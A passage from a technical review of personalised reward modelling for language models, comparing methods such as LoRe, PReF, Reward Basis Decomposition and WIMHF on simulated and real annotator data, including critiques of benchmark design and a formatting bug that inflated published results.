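*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) later compared LoRe, PReF, PAL and variational preference learning at the same three settings, using a different language model. The paper reports that its own method, which describes each user's taste as a probability distribution, beat them all. Like LoRe, this method produces weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so it has the same built-in match with the benchmark.

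Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with people, though they don't claim a close resemblance. They gave the simulated users survey questions that a large sample of Americans had answered, and measured how closely the distributions of answers matched on each question. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in an earlier study. But this comparison treats each question separately, while a reward basis depends on how one person's answers to different questions are related.

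### Users played by a language model

Shenfeld and colleagues planted preferences by instructing GPT-4o instead of writing an equation. Their Attributes dataset has seven qualities with two opposite traits each:

- length (verbose or concise)
- formality (formal or informal)
- humour (humorous or serious)
- elicitation (engaging or unengaging)
- politeness (polite or rude)
- enthusiasm (enthusiastic or demure)
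- confidence (confident or uncertain)

Each simulated user prefers two traits from different qualities, such as concise and polite. There are 21 ways to choose two qualities and four ways to choose a trait from each, which gives 84 users. All of them judged the same 100 pairs of answers, with each pair shown to GPT-4o in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

A low-rank basis fits these simulated users only approximately, because GPT-4o doesn't necessarily add up scores for two traits. But seven functions with positive and negative weights could describe the instructions exactly, and PReF used eight. Each trait also belongs to 12 of the 84 users, so a held-out user is usually a new combination of traits that the method has already seen.

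The researchers compared three methods after 5, 10 and 20 choices from each new user.

| Method | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues call these percentages win rates in the table's caption but AUC in the text. A win rate is how often a judge preferred a personalised answer to one from the original model, while AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one. Chance is 50% for both, and the numbers are plausible as either. If they are AUC, they measure how well each method predicts choices, but if they are win rates, they also depend on how well a language model turned the predictions into answers.

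The methods rank in the same order with five choices as with 20. With five, the gap between PReF and variational preference learning is within the margin of error, about 1.8 points for each method. With 20, PReF is clearly ahead, as expected, because it refits a user's weights to every new choice.

PAL's low scores are harder to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues tried eight training configurations for each method, and the one they chose for PAL had a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the others'. PAL trained for the same 500 steps, so it may have learned too little.

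PReF can also choose which pair to show a new user next, by selecting the one whose predicted outcome could change most given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. In a separate test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues don't state whether PReF selected its questions this way in the comparison above. If it did and the other methods received random ones, some of its lead would come from better questions rather than a better model of preferences.

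A separate reward model for each simulated user needed more than 500 choices from that user to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF, which shares a basis across users.

The simulated users in Attributes don't need to resemble real people, because the instruction to GPT-4o defines the right answer, but resemblance matters when a language model simulates particular people, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated version of PRISM. *PRISM-X* tested this practice. It brought back 530 PRISM participants, had each of them talk to and rank four language models, and had GPT-4o play the same people using their demographics, stated values and wishes for AI behaviour.

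GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held the conversations itself, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings, collected in the same session, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

The simulated rankings did match the human ones on average, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the four models' overall scores, although four models is a small sample. GPT-4o can thus predict a population's average preferences almost correctly while getting most individuals' preferences wrong. The simulation therefore misrepresents the individual differences that a reward basis is supposed to learn.

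### Two traps in planting preferences

Eldagla and colleagues describe two ways a planted-preference test can fail to test personalisation at all, one of which is writing separate answers for each simulated user.

Suppose Ana likes brevity and Ben likes politeness, and an ordinary answer has the embedding (0.5, 0.5). Ana compares it with a shorter answer written for her, (0.9, 0.5), and Ben compares it with a politer one written for him, (0.5, 0.9). Both choose the answer written for them, so their difference vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). A single reward direction, (1, 1), predicts both choices because it scores each tailored answer above the ordinary one, regardless of who is choosing.

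Having everyone judge the same answers solves this problem. If Ana and Ben both compare the short answer with the polite one, their difference vectors are (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4). Because these vectors are opposite, any direction that predicts Ana's choice correctly now predicts Ben's incorrectly.

The other mistake is to split the data into training and test sets by pair instead of by prompt. The dataset from Eldagla and colleagues has 14,400 preference pairs but only 1,200 answers, so each answer appears in 24 pairs on average. If a fifth of the pairs went into the test set at random, nearly every answer in it would also appear many times in training. A reward model could then score well on the test set by memorizing which answers usually win.

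Even a linear model can do this, because each embedding has 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,200 answers, so some reward direction can generally give the answers any set of scores. The leak also makes training look more useful than it is, because a baseline that never trained on these answers doesn't benefit from it. Eldagla and colleagues therefore hold out whole prompts with all their answers.

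The two earlier benchmarks largely avoid these problems. In PersonalLLM, users choose among the same eight answers to a prompt, and the test prompts are separate from the training prompts. In Attributes, all users judge the same pairs, and each prompt has only one pair, so splitting the data by pair is the same as splitting it by prompt.

### Sixty personas with known directions

The control by Eldagla and colleagues has 60 simulated users, or personas, each of whom likes a few of ten named concepts and dislikes a few others. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of answers that differ in that concept, and the average difference between the paired answers' embeddings became the concept's direction. Each of the 60 prompts has 20 answers, one for each end of each concept.

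A persona always chooses the answer that scores higher along its planted direction, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. The planted direction therefore predicts every choice correctly, and any accuracy below 100% is due to the method. On one split of the data, four reward directions gave these results for held-out pairs.

| Direction used for scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|
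| An existing reward model's direction | 0.480 |
| One direction fitted to everybody | 0.522 |
| A direction fitted to each persona | 0.911 |
| The planted direction | 1.000 |

This is a much stricter test of personalisation than PersonalLLM, where one shared reward was already right 86% of the time. Here, a shared reward is barely more accurate than chance. Averaged over four runs, accuracy was 0.40 higher with a persona's own fitted direction than with one fitted to another persona.

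Two personas made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because a pair judged by only one persona cannot show disagreement. Sixty prompts with 20 answers each allow 11,400 different pairs, so if the 14,400 choices were spread evenly, many pairs had only one judge.

High accuracy on this dataset is not evidence that a method has found ten concepts, because Reward Basis Decomposition reached an accuracy of 0.890 with one basis function, which can only sort the 60 personas into two opposing camps. LoRe scored 0.509 with one function and 0.888 with two, as expected because it doesn't allow negative weights. Accuracy stopped improving at about four functions.

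Part of the reason is that the concepts overlap. Eldagla and colleagues chose these ten from a set of twelve, which they measured as having about five independent directions. They also rejected personas whose directions were too similar, since two such personas would effectively be the same user.

A harder test is whether a persona's fitted direction is closer to its own planted direction than to any other persona's. In runs that varied how different the personas were, Reward Basis Decomposition passed this test for only about half of the personas. Chance is much lower, at 1 in 60 for the full group and 1 in 11 for the smallest group tested. The method also beat LoRe in 10 of 12 paired runs, by 16 percentage points on average.

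A small example shows how a method can predict choices well while identifying the hidden dimensions poorly. Suppose two personas care mostly about brevity, but one slightly likes politeness and the other slightly dislikes it, so their directions are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). If a model gives both of them the direction (2, 0), and answers differ equally in all directions, it will predict 92% of each persona's choices but miss their disagreement about politeness, which is the only difference between them. This may be good enough for a developer who wants to rank answers, but not for a researcher who wants to know why each person chose as they did.

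### A planted signal in real embeddings

Answers written to express ten concepts are tidier than real ones. Eldagla and colleagues therefore also planted a preference in PRISM, keeping the embeddings of its real answers. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it from the difference vectors, and added an artificial one, so that half the users favoured the direction and half opposed it. Each user had 15 pairs, about as many as in PRISM.

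Test accuracy was 0.54 with no added signal and 0.83 with a signal half as long as a typical difference vector. A direction fitted to each user scored 0.88, compared with 0.57 for a shared direction, and the method assigned 99% of users to the correct group. The results were almost the same whether the planted direction was random or represented confidence or fluency.

Fifteen choices per user can be enough to detect a personal preference in PRISM's embeddings. This makes the small number of choices a less likely explanation for why the same method found no reliable personal differences in the unmodified data.

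The planted signal was very strong, though. A difference vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, along a random direction. The weakest signal in the published results has a component of 0.5, about 32 times as large. The simulated users also had the simplest kind of disagreement, with two groups whose tastes were exactly opposite.

When the signal was made eight times stronger, test accuracy stayed at 0.83, but the reported alignment between the learned basis and the planted direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10. The researchers don't explain this drop. Here too, accurate predictions did not guarantee that the method had found the planted direction.

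Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker than the planted ones or take another form. Repeating the experiment with progressively weaker planted preferences until the method no longer finds them would show how strong a preference must be for 15 choices to reveal it.

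## Tests on real annotators

With real annotators, researchers can only check a method's predictions, because they have no planted preferences to compare its results with, as they do with simulated users. They test whether a model that is given the annotator's identity predicts held-out choices better than a single reward shared by all annotators.

The apparent gain from a personal model depends heavily on the quality of the shared reward it is compared with. Eldagla and colleagues compared several shared rewards on PRISM, all using embeddings from the same existing reward model. That model picked the chosen answer in 59.0% of held-out pairs. A single direction fitted to the training pairs by logistic regression was correct in 57.6%, and the population direction from Reward Basis Decomposition in 63.3%. These three rewards differ by up to 5.7 points, although none uses information about individuals.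 A personal model could therefore beat a weak shared reward by several points without learning anything about individual annotators.

### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on TL;DR and PRISM. For TL;DR, they learned the basis from 20 workers, then fitted weights for 20 new workers from 50 choices each. For PRISM, they used 643 participants to learn the basis and another 643 as newcomers, with about four choices each. LoRe correctly predicted 66.2% of the new TL;DR workers' choices, compared with 60.0% for a shared reward. On PRISM, the figures were 71.0% and 61.0%.

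LoRe's lead over the shared reward on TL;DR depends on how much data the shared reward gets. The 66.2% comes from a test with 100 choices from each training worker. With 150 choices each, the shared reward rises by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5, which cuts the lead to 2.4 points. Even then, training used only 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 pairs that the paper's figures imply were available from these workers. A shared reward trained on all of them might have closed the rest of the gap.

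The PRISM result is more surprising, because four choices give very little information about a person. The other two personalized methods in the same test, PAL and variational preference learning, did slightly worse on new annotators than the shared reward.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues later reran the same methods with a much smaller language model, of 0.6 billion parameters, and trained all of it instead of keeping its embeddings fixed. The table gives accuracy for new users in percent.

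| Test | Shared reward | Variational preference learning | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 choices per training worker, original | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| TL;DR, 100 choices per training worker, rerun | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training worker, original | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training worker, rerun | 60.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
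| PRISM, original | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| PRISM, rerun | 60.2 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 59.7 |

In the rerun, LoRe keeps a small lead on TL;DR, but its ten-point lead on PRISM disappears, even though newcomers supplied more choices than in the original test (9.6 on average).

### What the formatting fault explains

One possible explanation is the formatting fault in LoRe's released code, which left brackets around every rejected answer. The held-out pairs had the same brackets, which inflated test accuracy. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the same as the existing reward model's. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because these had no rejected answer, only an empty pair of brackets in its place.

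The team doesn't name the dataset behind these two figures in the appendix, but it is almost certainly PRISM. The existing reward model scores 0.590 on PRISM and about 0.64 on Community Alignment, and the team had to recompute the PRISM embeddings because of the fault.

The link to the published 71.0% is less certain. Eldagla and colleagues base it on private correspondence with LoRe's developers and cite no published correction. The April 2025 text of the LoRe paper doesn't contain a correction either.

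The fault as described also doesn't reproduce the published pattern. The released code gives 98%, not 71%. The brackets look the same for every annotator, so a shared reward trained on the same embeddings should have learned to spot them too, yet the paper reports 61.0% for it. The published runs probably differed from the released code in a way nobody has described. But neither of the two later tests found any advantage for LoRe on PRISM, so the 71.0% is not good evidence that four choices are enough to personalise a reward model. Whether the fault affected the TL;DR figures is unknown.

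### Taking the personal part away

A fairer test compares a personalized model with its own shared part. In Reward Basis Decomposition, this means setting each annotator's deviation to zero after training.

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test on English conversations in Community Alignment from 200 annotators, each with at least 50 usable pairs (median 225). They held out whole conversation turns and repeated the test with five random seeds and bases of 1 to 20 functions.

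The existing reward model scored 0.640. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 0.030 more, with a standard deviation of 0.004, while LoRe scored 0.032 less with bases of five or more functions. LoRe had memorised its training data, and was right on 99.5% of training pairs but only 61% of held-out pairs. With only one function, LoRe almost matched the existing reward model. The gap between the two methods therefore reflects the penalties that Reward Basis Decomposition uses to prevent memorising, and is weak evidence about personal taste.

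The deviations contributed −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero. The whole gain of 0.030 came from the population direction. Several checks gave the same result:

- Removing the penalty on deviations did not help, so the penalty was not hiding a useful personal signal.
- Annotators with more data gained nothing either, including the 37 who had at least 250 pairs.
- On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another, randomly chosen person. For the simulated personas, the same comparison had shown a gain of 0.40.

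The researchers also measured how much these annotators have in common. They split 941 of them into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with an accuracy of 0.670, compared with 0.672 for the direction fitted to that other half.

These tests measure what the deviations add at prediction time. Training with deviations may also have improved the population direction, for example by absorbing some of the quirks of individual annotators, and the tests can't rule this out. The population direction beat the logistic regression direction on both datasets, but the penalties could also explain that.

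The same team also tested how well the method adapts to new annotators. They learned the basis and population direction from 140 annotators, then fitted a deviation for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new annotator | Population direction alone | After adaptation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
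| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

Adaptation never helped, and with five or ten pairs it probably hurt somewhat by fitting noise. The population direction alone beat the existing reward model by 0.029 on these new annotators, almost exactly the same margin as on the annotators it was trained on.

This second test depends partly on the first, because its basis came from annotators whose deviations had turned out to be useless. The basis may therefore lack the directions along which new annotators differ.

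### A personal taste for paragraphs

Movva and colleagues found a preference that varies between annotators in the same dataset by working in the opposite order. They first trained their sparse autoencoder to find features in which the answers differ, then estimated how much each feature's effect varies between annotators.

Annotators differed most on the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. This feature's average weight was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. Most annotators prefer lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. The next most variable features had a standard deviation of about 0.22. They include an emphasis on environmental sustainability and the use of cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details.

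To test whether personal weights improve prediction, the researchers fitted shared weights to the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. A statistical prior kept the personal weight close to the shared one unless the person's choices were good evidence for a different value. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's other conversations rose by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain. When few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most in format gave larger gains than choosing at random.

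| | Reward Basis Decomposition | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 200, of whom 60 served as newcomers in one test | The more active half |
| Data per person | Median of 225 pairs, or 5 to 50 pairs for newcomers | 1 to 16 conversations |
| What can vary between people | A deviation within a learned basis of 1 to 20 functions | The weight on one formatting feature |
| Shared baseline | Population direction in a reward model's embeddings | Weights on 32 sparse features |
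| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Personal gain | −0.0007 ± 0.0019, and none for newcomers | Up to 1.1% |

The shared baseline built on sparse features is fairly weak. Across all of Community Alignment, it reaches an AUC of 0.687, compared with 0.711 for the full embeddings the features came from and 0.769 for a fine-tuned reward model. Adding the 0.011 gain from personalization would still leave it behind both shared models. Nobody has tested whether the gain would hold with a stronger baseline, although even a better shared reward couldn't favor lists for one person and paragraphs for another.

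Part of the gain may come from a difference between groups of annotators rather than from individual taste. The shared weights come from the less active annotators, and the test uses the more active ones. If active annotators as a group care more or less about lists than less active ones do, adjusting the weight for each of them would improve predictions even if they all had the same taste. Refitting one shared weight to the active annotators would separate the group difference from individual taste. The large spread between individuals suggests that at least some of the gain comes from individual taste.

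The two results are compatible if each is read narrowly. Eldagla and colleagues report that their deviations gave no reliable benefit in their setup, and they caution that this doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. But they also make the broader claim that disagreement in these datasets can't be recovered as personal reward directions. The result from Movva and colleagues counts against that claim, because a personal weight on a formatting feature is a small personal change in reward direction.

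Reward Basis Decomposition probably missed this difference because its task was harder. It had to learn from the choices which directions matter, then estimate each person's position along all of them. Movva and colleagues already had 32 candidate features, picked the one that varied most and estimated one number per person. The effect is also small. An AUC gain of 0.011 corresponds to roughly 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, since only a minority of pairs differ much in any one feature. A gain of that size would still have been visible in the test by Eldagla and colleagues, at about four times the standard deviation they report. Adding a formatting direction to their basis and repeating the test could settle the matter.

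### Replacing weights with distributions

A person's weights are uncertain when they are estimated from only a few choices, and LoRe and PReF don't account for this uncertainty in their predictions. Lee, Kweon and colleagues try to do so with variational reward factorization.

An encoder turns each of a person's past choices into a separate bell-shaped distribution over positions in a 64-dimensional space of tastes. The method multiplies these distributions into one for the person, which amounts to averaging the positions with more weight on choices that the encoder treats as informative. Each basis function also has a distribution in this space, and the function gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the person's in position and width. The weights are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe. The method needs no fitting for a new person.

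The method also makes less confident predictions when the basis functions disagree. Let m be the weighted average of the functions' score gaps for a pair, and s their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

σ(m / √(1 + πs/8)).

Suppose two functions have equal weight and score gaps of 3 and −1. Then m = 1 and s = 4. The prediction drops from σ(1) = 0.73 to 0.65. If all the weight were on the first function, s would be zero and the prediction would stay at σ(3) = 0.95.

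Both steps measure uncertainty about the person in unexpected ways. Multiplying bell curves always gives a narrower one, however far apart they are. Two choices that point in opposite directions therefore reduce the measured uncertainty as much as two that agree, unless the encoder has already marked them as uninformative. The variance s is large for anyone with a mixed set of weights, even someone known to care equally about two qualities.

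On new PRISM participants, the method scored 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for a shared reward. On TL;DR, with 150 choices per training worker, it scored 62.4%, and the shared reward scored 60.4%. These are the best results in the rerun, but a lead of one or two points could come from something other than learning the individual's preferences.

One reason for doubt is that the shared reward was badly overconfident. It picked the right answer about 60% of the time, but its average loss was 0.686 on PRISM and 0.728 and 0.757 in the two TL;DR tests. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the shared reward's probabilities were only slightly better than that on PRISM and worse in both TL;DR tests. The new method reduced the loss on PRISM to 0.635. Without its adjustment for disagreement between functions, its accuracy on new PRISM participants fell to 58.1%, below the shared reward. The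 method's lead therefore depends on an adjustment that limits overconfidence in training, and the shared reward had no equivalent.

The lead over PAL, the best rival on PRISM, was also largest when the method had seen only one choice from each newcomer, at 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 points with all the available choices. If the advantage came from learning about individuals, it should grow as they make more choices. The researchers credit the shared basis, which lets a newcomer benefit from patterns in the whole population, but this is close to saying the method has learned a better shared reward. Training the same model with identical weights for everyone, or giving each newcomer somebody else's choices, would show how much each person's own choices matter.

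### Would people make the same choice again?

No model can predict a choice that the person would not repeat. Measuring how often people repeat their choices requires showing them the same pair twice, which researchers rarely do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, includes a small test of this kind. Ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 17 of the 29 initial preferences that were slight (58.6%), which is not much better than chance, and 74% of the other 46.

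These figures imply a limit on accuracy. Suppose a person picks answer A with probability p each time they see a pair, regardless of what they picked before. They will make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every pair is equally hard, a 68% repetition rate means people pick their preferred answer 80% of the time, so a perfect model of each person would be 80% accurate. If people are instead certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is 68%. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a limit between these two.

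Shared rewards already come close to the lower end of this range on Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues' population direction is correct about 67% of the time, and Movva and colleagues' best fine-tuned reward model reaches 68.7%. If those annotators are as inconsistent as the ten people in the retest, personalisation could add between 0 and about 11 percentage points.

The comparison is rough. With only 75 comparisons, the true repetition rate could be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and deciding whether an assistant should bring up a user's past may be harder than other choices. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some who didn't repeat a preference may have stopped having one rather than reversed it.

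Two other studies tested annotators' consistency, but neither isolates how consistent one person's preferences are. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified human judges often contradict themselves when the order of two answers is reversed. But different people saw the two orders, so the figures mix inconsistency with ordinary disagreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, and gave stable ratings of how similar the two answers were. They weren't asked which answer they preferred, and people may well rate similarity consistently but still waver in their preferences.

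### Why knowing the person adds so little

The gains could be small because researchers have too little data on each person, people choose inconsistently, embeddings leave out what people disagree about, or people hardly differ on these prompts.

The estimates from Movva and colleagues can be used to calculate roughly how much data is enough. They scale each feature to a variance of 1, so an estimate of one person's weight from n independent pairs has an error variance of at least about 4/n. The table shows the largest share of the variation in estimated weights that could reflect real differences between people. Its columns are the number of pairs per person in PRISM, the largest number given to newcomers in the adaptation test, and the number of training pairs for the median annotator in Eldagla and colleagues' main test.

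| Feature | Standard deviation of weights across annotators | 15 pairs | 50 pairs | 135 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | 0.42 | 40% | 69% | 86% |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.22 | 15% | 38% | 62% |
| Outdoor activities | 0.07 | 2% | 6% | 14% |

With 15 pairs, more than half the variation is noise, even for the feature on which people differ most. Lack of data is therefore a good explanation for the failure on PRISM. The same method did recover a planted preference there, but that preference was far stronger than the differences between real annotators. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, because its annotators supplied enough pairs to estimate the larger differences one at a time. Estimating many at once is harder, and Movva and colleagues say that even this dataset has too little data per annotator to do so reliably.

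Inconsistent choices make the shortage worse, and they also reduce what a perfect personal model could gain. Barreto and colleagues give a formula for that gain. If p is the probability that a given person picks answer A, the gain from knowing the person is

average of max(p, 1 − p) − max(average p, 1 − average p),

where both averages run over people. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, 10% prefer B, and everyone follows their own preference 80% of the time. A shared reward that always predicts A is right 74% of the time and a perfect personal model 80%, so the gain is 6 points. If people follow their preference only 65% of the time, the gain is 3 points. With an even split it would be 30 points in the first case and 15 in the second. Large gains need prompts on which people are divided and sure of their views.

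The evidence on embeddings is mixed. Eldagla and colleagues used a single reward model, whose training may have discarded differences that don't affect general quality. Their test with planted preferences can't show such a loss, because they planted the preferences in the embeddings. But Lee, Kweon and colleagues trained the whole language model together with the basis, and still gained little. Replacing their model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion raised accuracy on new PRISM participants only from 60.6% to 61.2%. Better embeddings might still help, but a larger model alone does not seem to produce them.

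The remaining possibility is that people's stable preferences on these prompts are mostly alike. The formatting result shows that they are not identical, and Movva and colleagues also found that some preferences vary with education, country and politics, though their test seems to treat all of an annotator's choices as independent, which would overstate the certainty of these group differences. Still, most disagreement between people could be noise. Pitis and colleagues report that two annotators agree on about 65% of ordinary pairs. If that figure and the 68% self-agreement from the retest applied to the same pairs, two people would disagree 35% of the time and one person would disagree with themselves 32% of the time. By the formula of Saravanan and colleagues, stable disagreement would then be 0.06, on a scale where two equal camps with fixed, opposite preferences score 1.

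Those two percentages come from different people doing different tasks, so 0.06 is only an illustration. Community Alignment could provide a real estimate, because many of its prompts have at least ten judges. If some of those judges rated the same answers again a few weeks later, researchers could calculate stable disagreement for each kind of prompt and see where a personal model has anything to learn.

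## Describing preference datasets with sparse features

Knowing who made a choice added little to the predictions in those tests. A reward model trained on such data therefore learns mostly shared preferences, and a developer may want to know what those preferences are before training an assistant on them. Identifying them doesn't require a record of who made each choice. Movva and colleagues designed their method, WIMHF (short for the paper's title), mainly to describe the shared preferences in a dataset. The personal weights on paragraphs and lists are one application of it.

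### From two answers to a named feature

WIMHF first converts each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers with a general-purpose OpenAI model, then subtracts one embedding from the other. The order of the two answers is random, so the difference contains no information about which one was preferred. The researchers leave out the prompt because including it raised AUC by less than 0.01 on average. They suspect that the question can usually be inferred from the answer.

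The sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from its 32 features. The limit of four active features is an average, so one pair can use seven and another only one. The network also keeps negative values. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does. When the researchers set negative values to zero, as sparse autoencoders often do, the network learned many features twice, once for each answer. A network with 128 features produced more duplicates and predicted choices no better.

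GPT-5 then writes five descriptions of each feature, each based on a different set of five pairs with high values. To check each description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marks which answer fits the description better, or neither. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is called fidelity. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance.

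This test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Average fidelity is 0.33, so the marks account for roughly 11% of the variation in a feature's values. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the marks take only three values, but the names are still rough. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, formal tone is associated with winning, while another described as a neutral, informational tone without personal opinions is associated with losing. Movva and colleagues advise treating a name as a starting point and reading the underlying examples.

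The choices come in only at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it goes with longer answers. The researchers convert the result into a change in win rate between having more of the feature than the other answer and having less. Because the order of answers is random, an effect of +20 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time, after allowing for length.

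### Sparse or perpendicular?

Principal components must be perpendicular, while sparse features only have to be rare enough that a few can describe each pair, so the two methods can find different axes. Suppose that adding emojis moves an embedding by (1, 0) and an informal tone moves it by (0.6, 0.8). Half the pairs differ only in emojis and the other half only in tone. The first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the two directions and accounts for 80% of the variance. The second contrasts tone with emojis. Every pair has a nonzero value on both components, even though it differs in only one way. An autoencoder limited to one feature per pair does best by learning (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), because it can then reconstruct every pair exactly.

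Sparsity cannot separate qualities that always occur together. If every informal answer also had emojis, the autoencoder would learn a single feature along (0.89, 0.45), the same blend as the first component. Sparsity is also a poor assumption for length, which WIMHF handles separately in the regression.

Movva and colleagues ran the same naming and checking steps on two alternatives, 32 principal components and the 32 embedding dimensions with the most variance. They averaged the results over seven datasets.

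| | Average fidelity | Features with a description that passed | Passed and not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 of 32 | 18.0 |
| Single embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 of 32 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 of 32 | 4.6 |

The comparison favours sparse features because the check uses only pairs in which a feature is nonzero. A sparse feature is nonzero in about an eighth of pairs, where the difference should be easy to see. A principal component is nonzero in almost all pairs, including many where its value is too small for a reader to notice. But single embedding numbers have the same disadvantage and still did much better than principal components. Components of reward-model embeddings, which Luo and colleagues used, may be easier to name than the components tested here.

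### What a dataset can measure

The steps before the regression don't use the choices between answers. They describe how a dataset's answers differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. The regression then estimates expressed preferences, the differences that are associated with an answer being chosen. A developer can run the first steps on a sample of answers to check whether they differ in the qualities of interest before paying anyone to compare them.

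The features found in a preference dataset depend heavily on the answers it contains, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Both projects asked participants to have conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with subjects such as abortion. Community Alignment used a single model prompted to give varied answers, and its features concern content, such as luxury versus budget options or practical steps versus advice about mindset.

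Of the other five datasets, LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots on a public site. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF also focuses on safety. The Reddit data pair comments written by people, and the preferred comment has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. The last is a mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The results therefore don't cover coding or mathematics.

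| Dataset | Named features | Of these, linked to choices | AUC, sparse features | AUC, fine-tuned reward model | One of the largest effects, in points of win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.716 | Refusing a request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | 0.687 | 0.769 | Paragraphs instead of lists: −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | 0.587 | 0.789 | Complying with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
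| PRISM | 23 | 13 | 0.671 | 0.722 | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply: +44 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | 0.717 | 0.833 | Concise, direct advice: +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | – | – | Fulfilling a harmful request: −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | – | – | Coherent, fluent language: +43 |

The number of features linked to choices depends partly on dataset size. Community Alignment is the largest of the seven datasets, so even small effects in it are statistically significant.

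Movva and colleagues measure how much the features capture by comparing their AUC above chance with that of a fine-tuned reward model with 3 billion parameters. On LMArena, the features reach 0.200 and the reward model 0.216, a share of 93%. The share averages 67% across the only five datasets with published scores, and is just 30% on HH-RLHF. Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since the full embeddings reach an AUC of only 0.647. Embeddings that combine prompt and answer raise this to 0.674, so part of what makes an answer good on HH-RLHF seems to depend on the question.

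Some participants in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. WIMHF never uses these notes, so they provide a separate check on its features. In 5,000 cases, a language model judged whether a note mentioned any of the features active in that pair of answers. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. A match counts even if the annotator disliked a quality that the regression links to winning, so the check only tests which qualities people noticed.

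### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features with similar names in two datasets may not represent the same thing. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose twelve descriptions that apply widely. They took 10,000 random pairs from each dataset, had a language model mark which answer in each pair better fitted each description, and ran the same regression on the marks.

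Some effects change sign between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on LMArena but has the largest negative effect of the twelve in PRISM. Reddit users favour answers that stress harms and negative consequences, while annotators in Community Alignment don't. The researchers picked descriptions that looked interesting, so we can't infer from the results how common such reversals are. We also can't conclude that Reddit users and paid annotators have different tastes, because the prompts and answers differ too.

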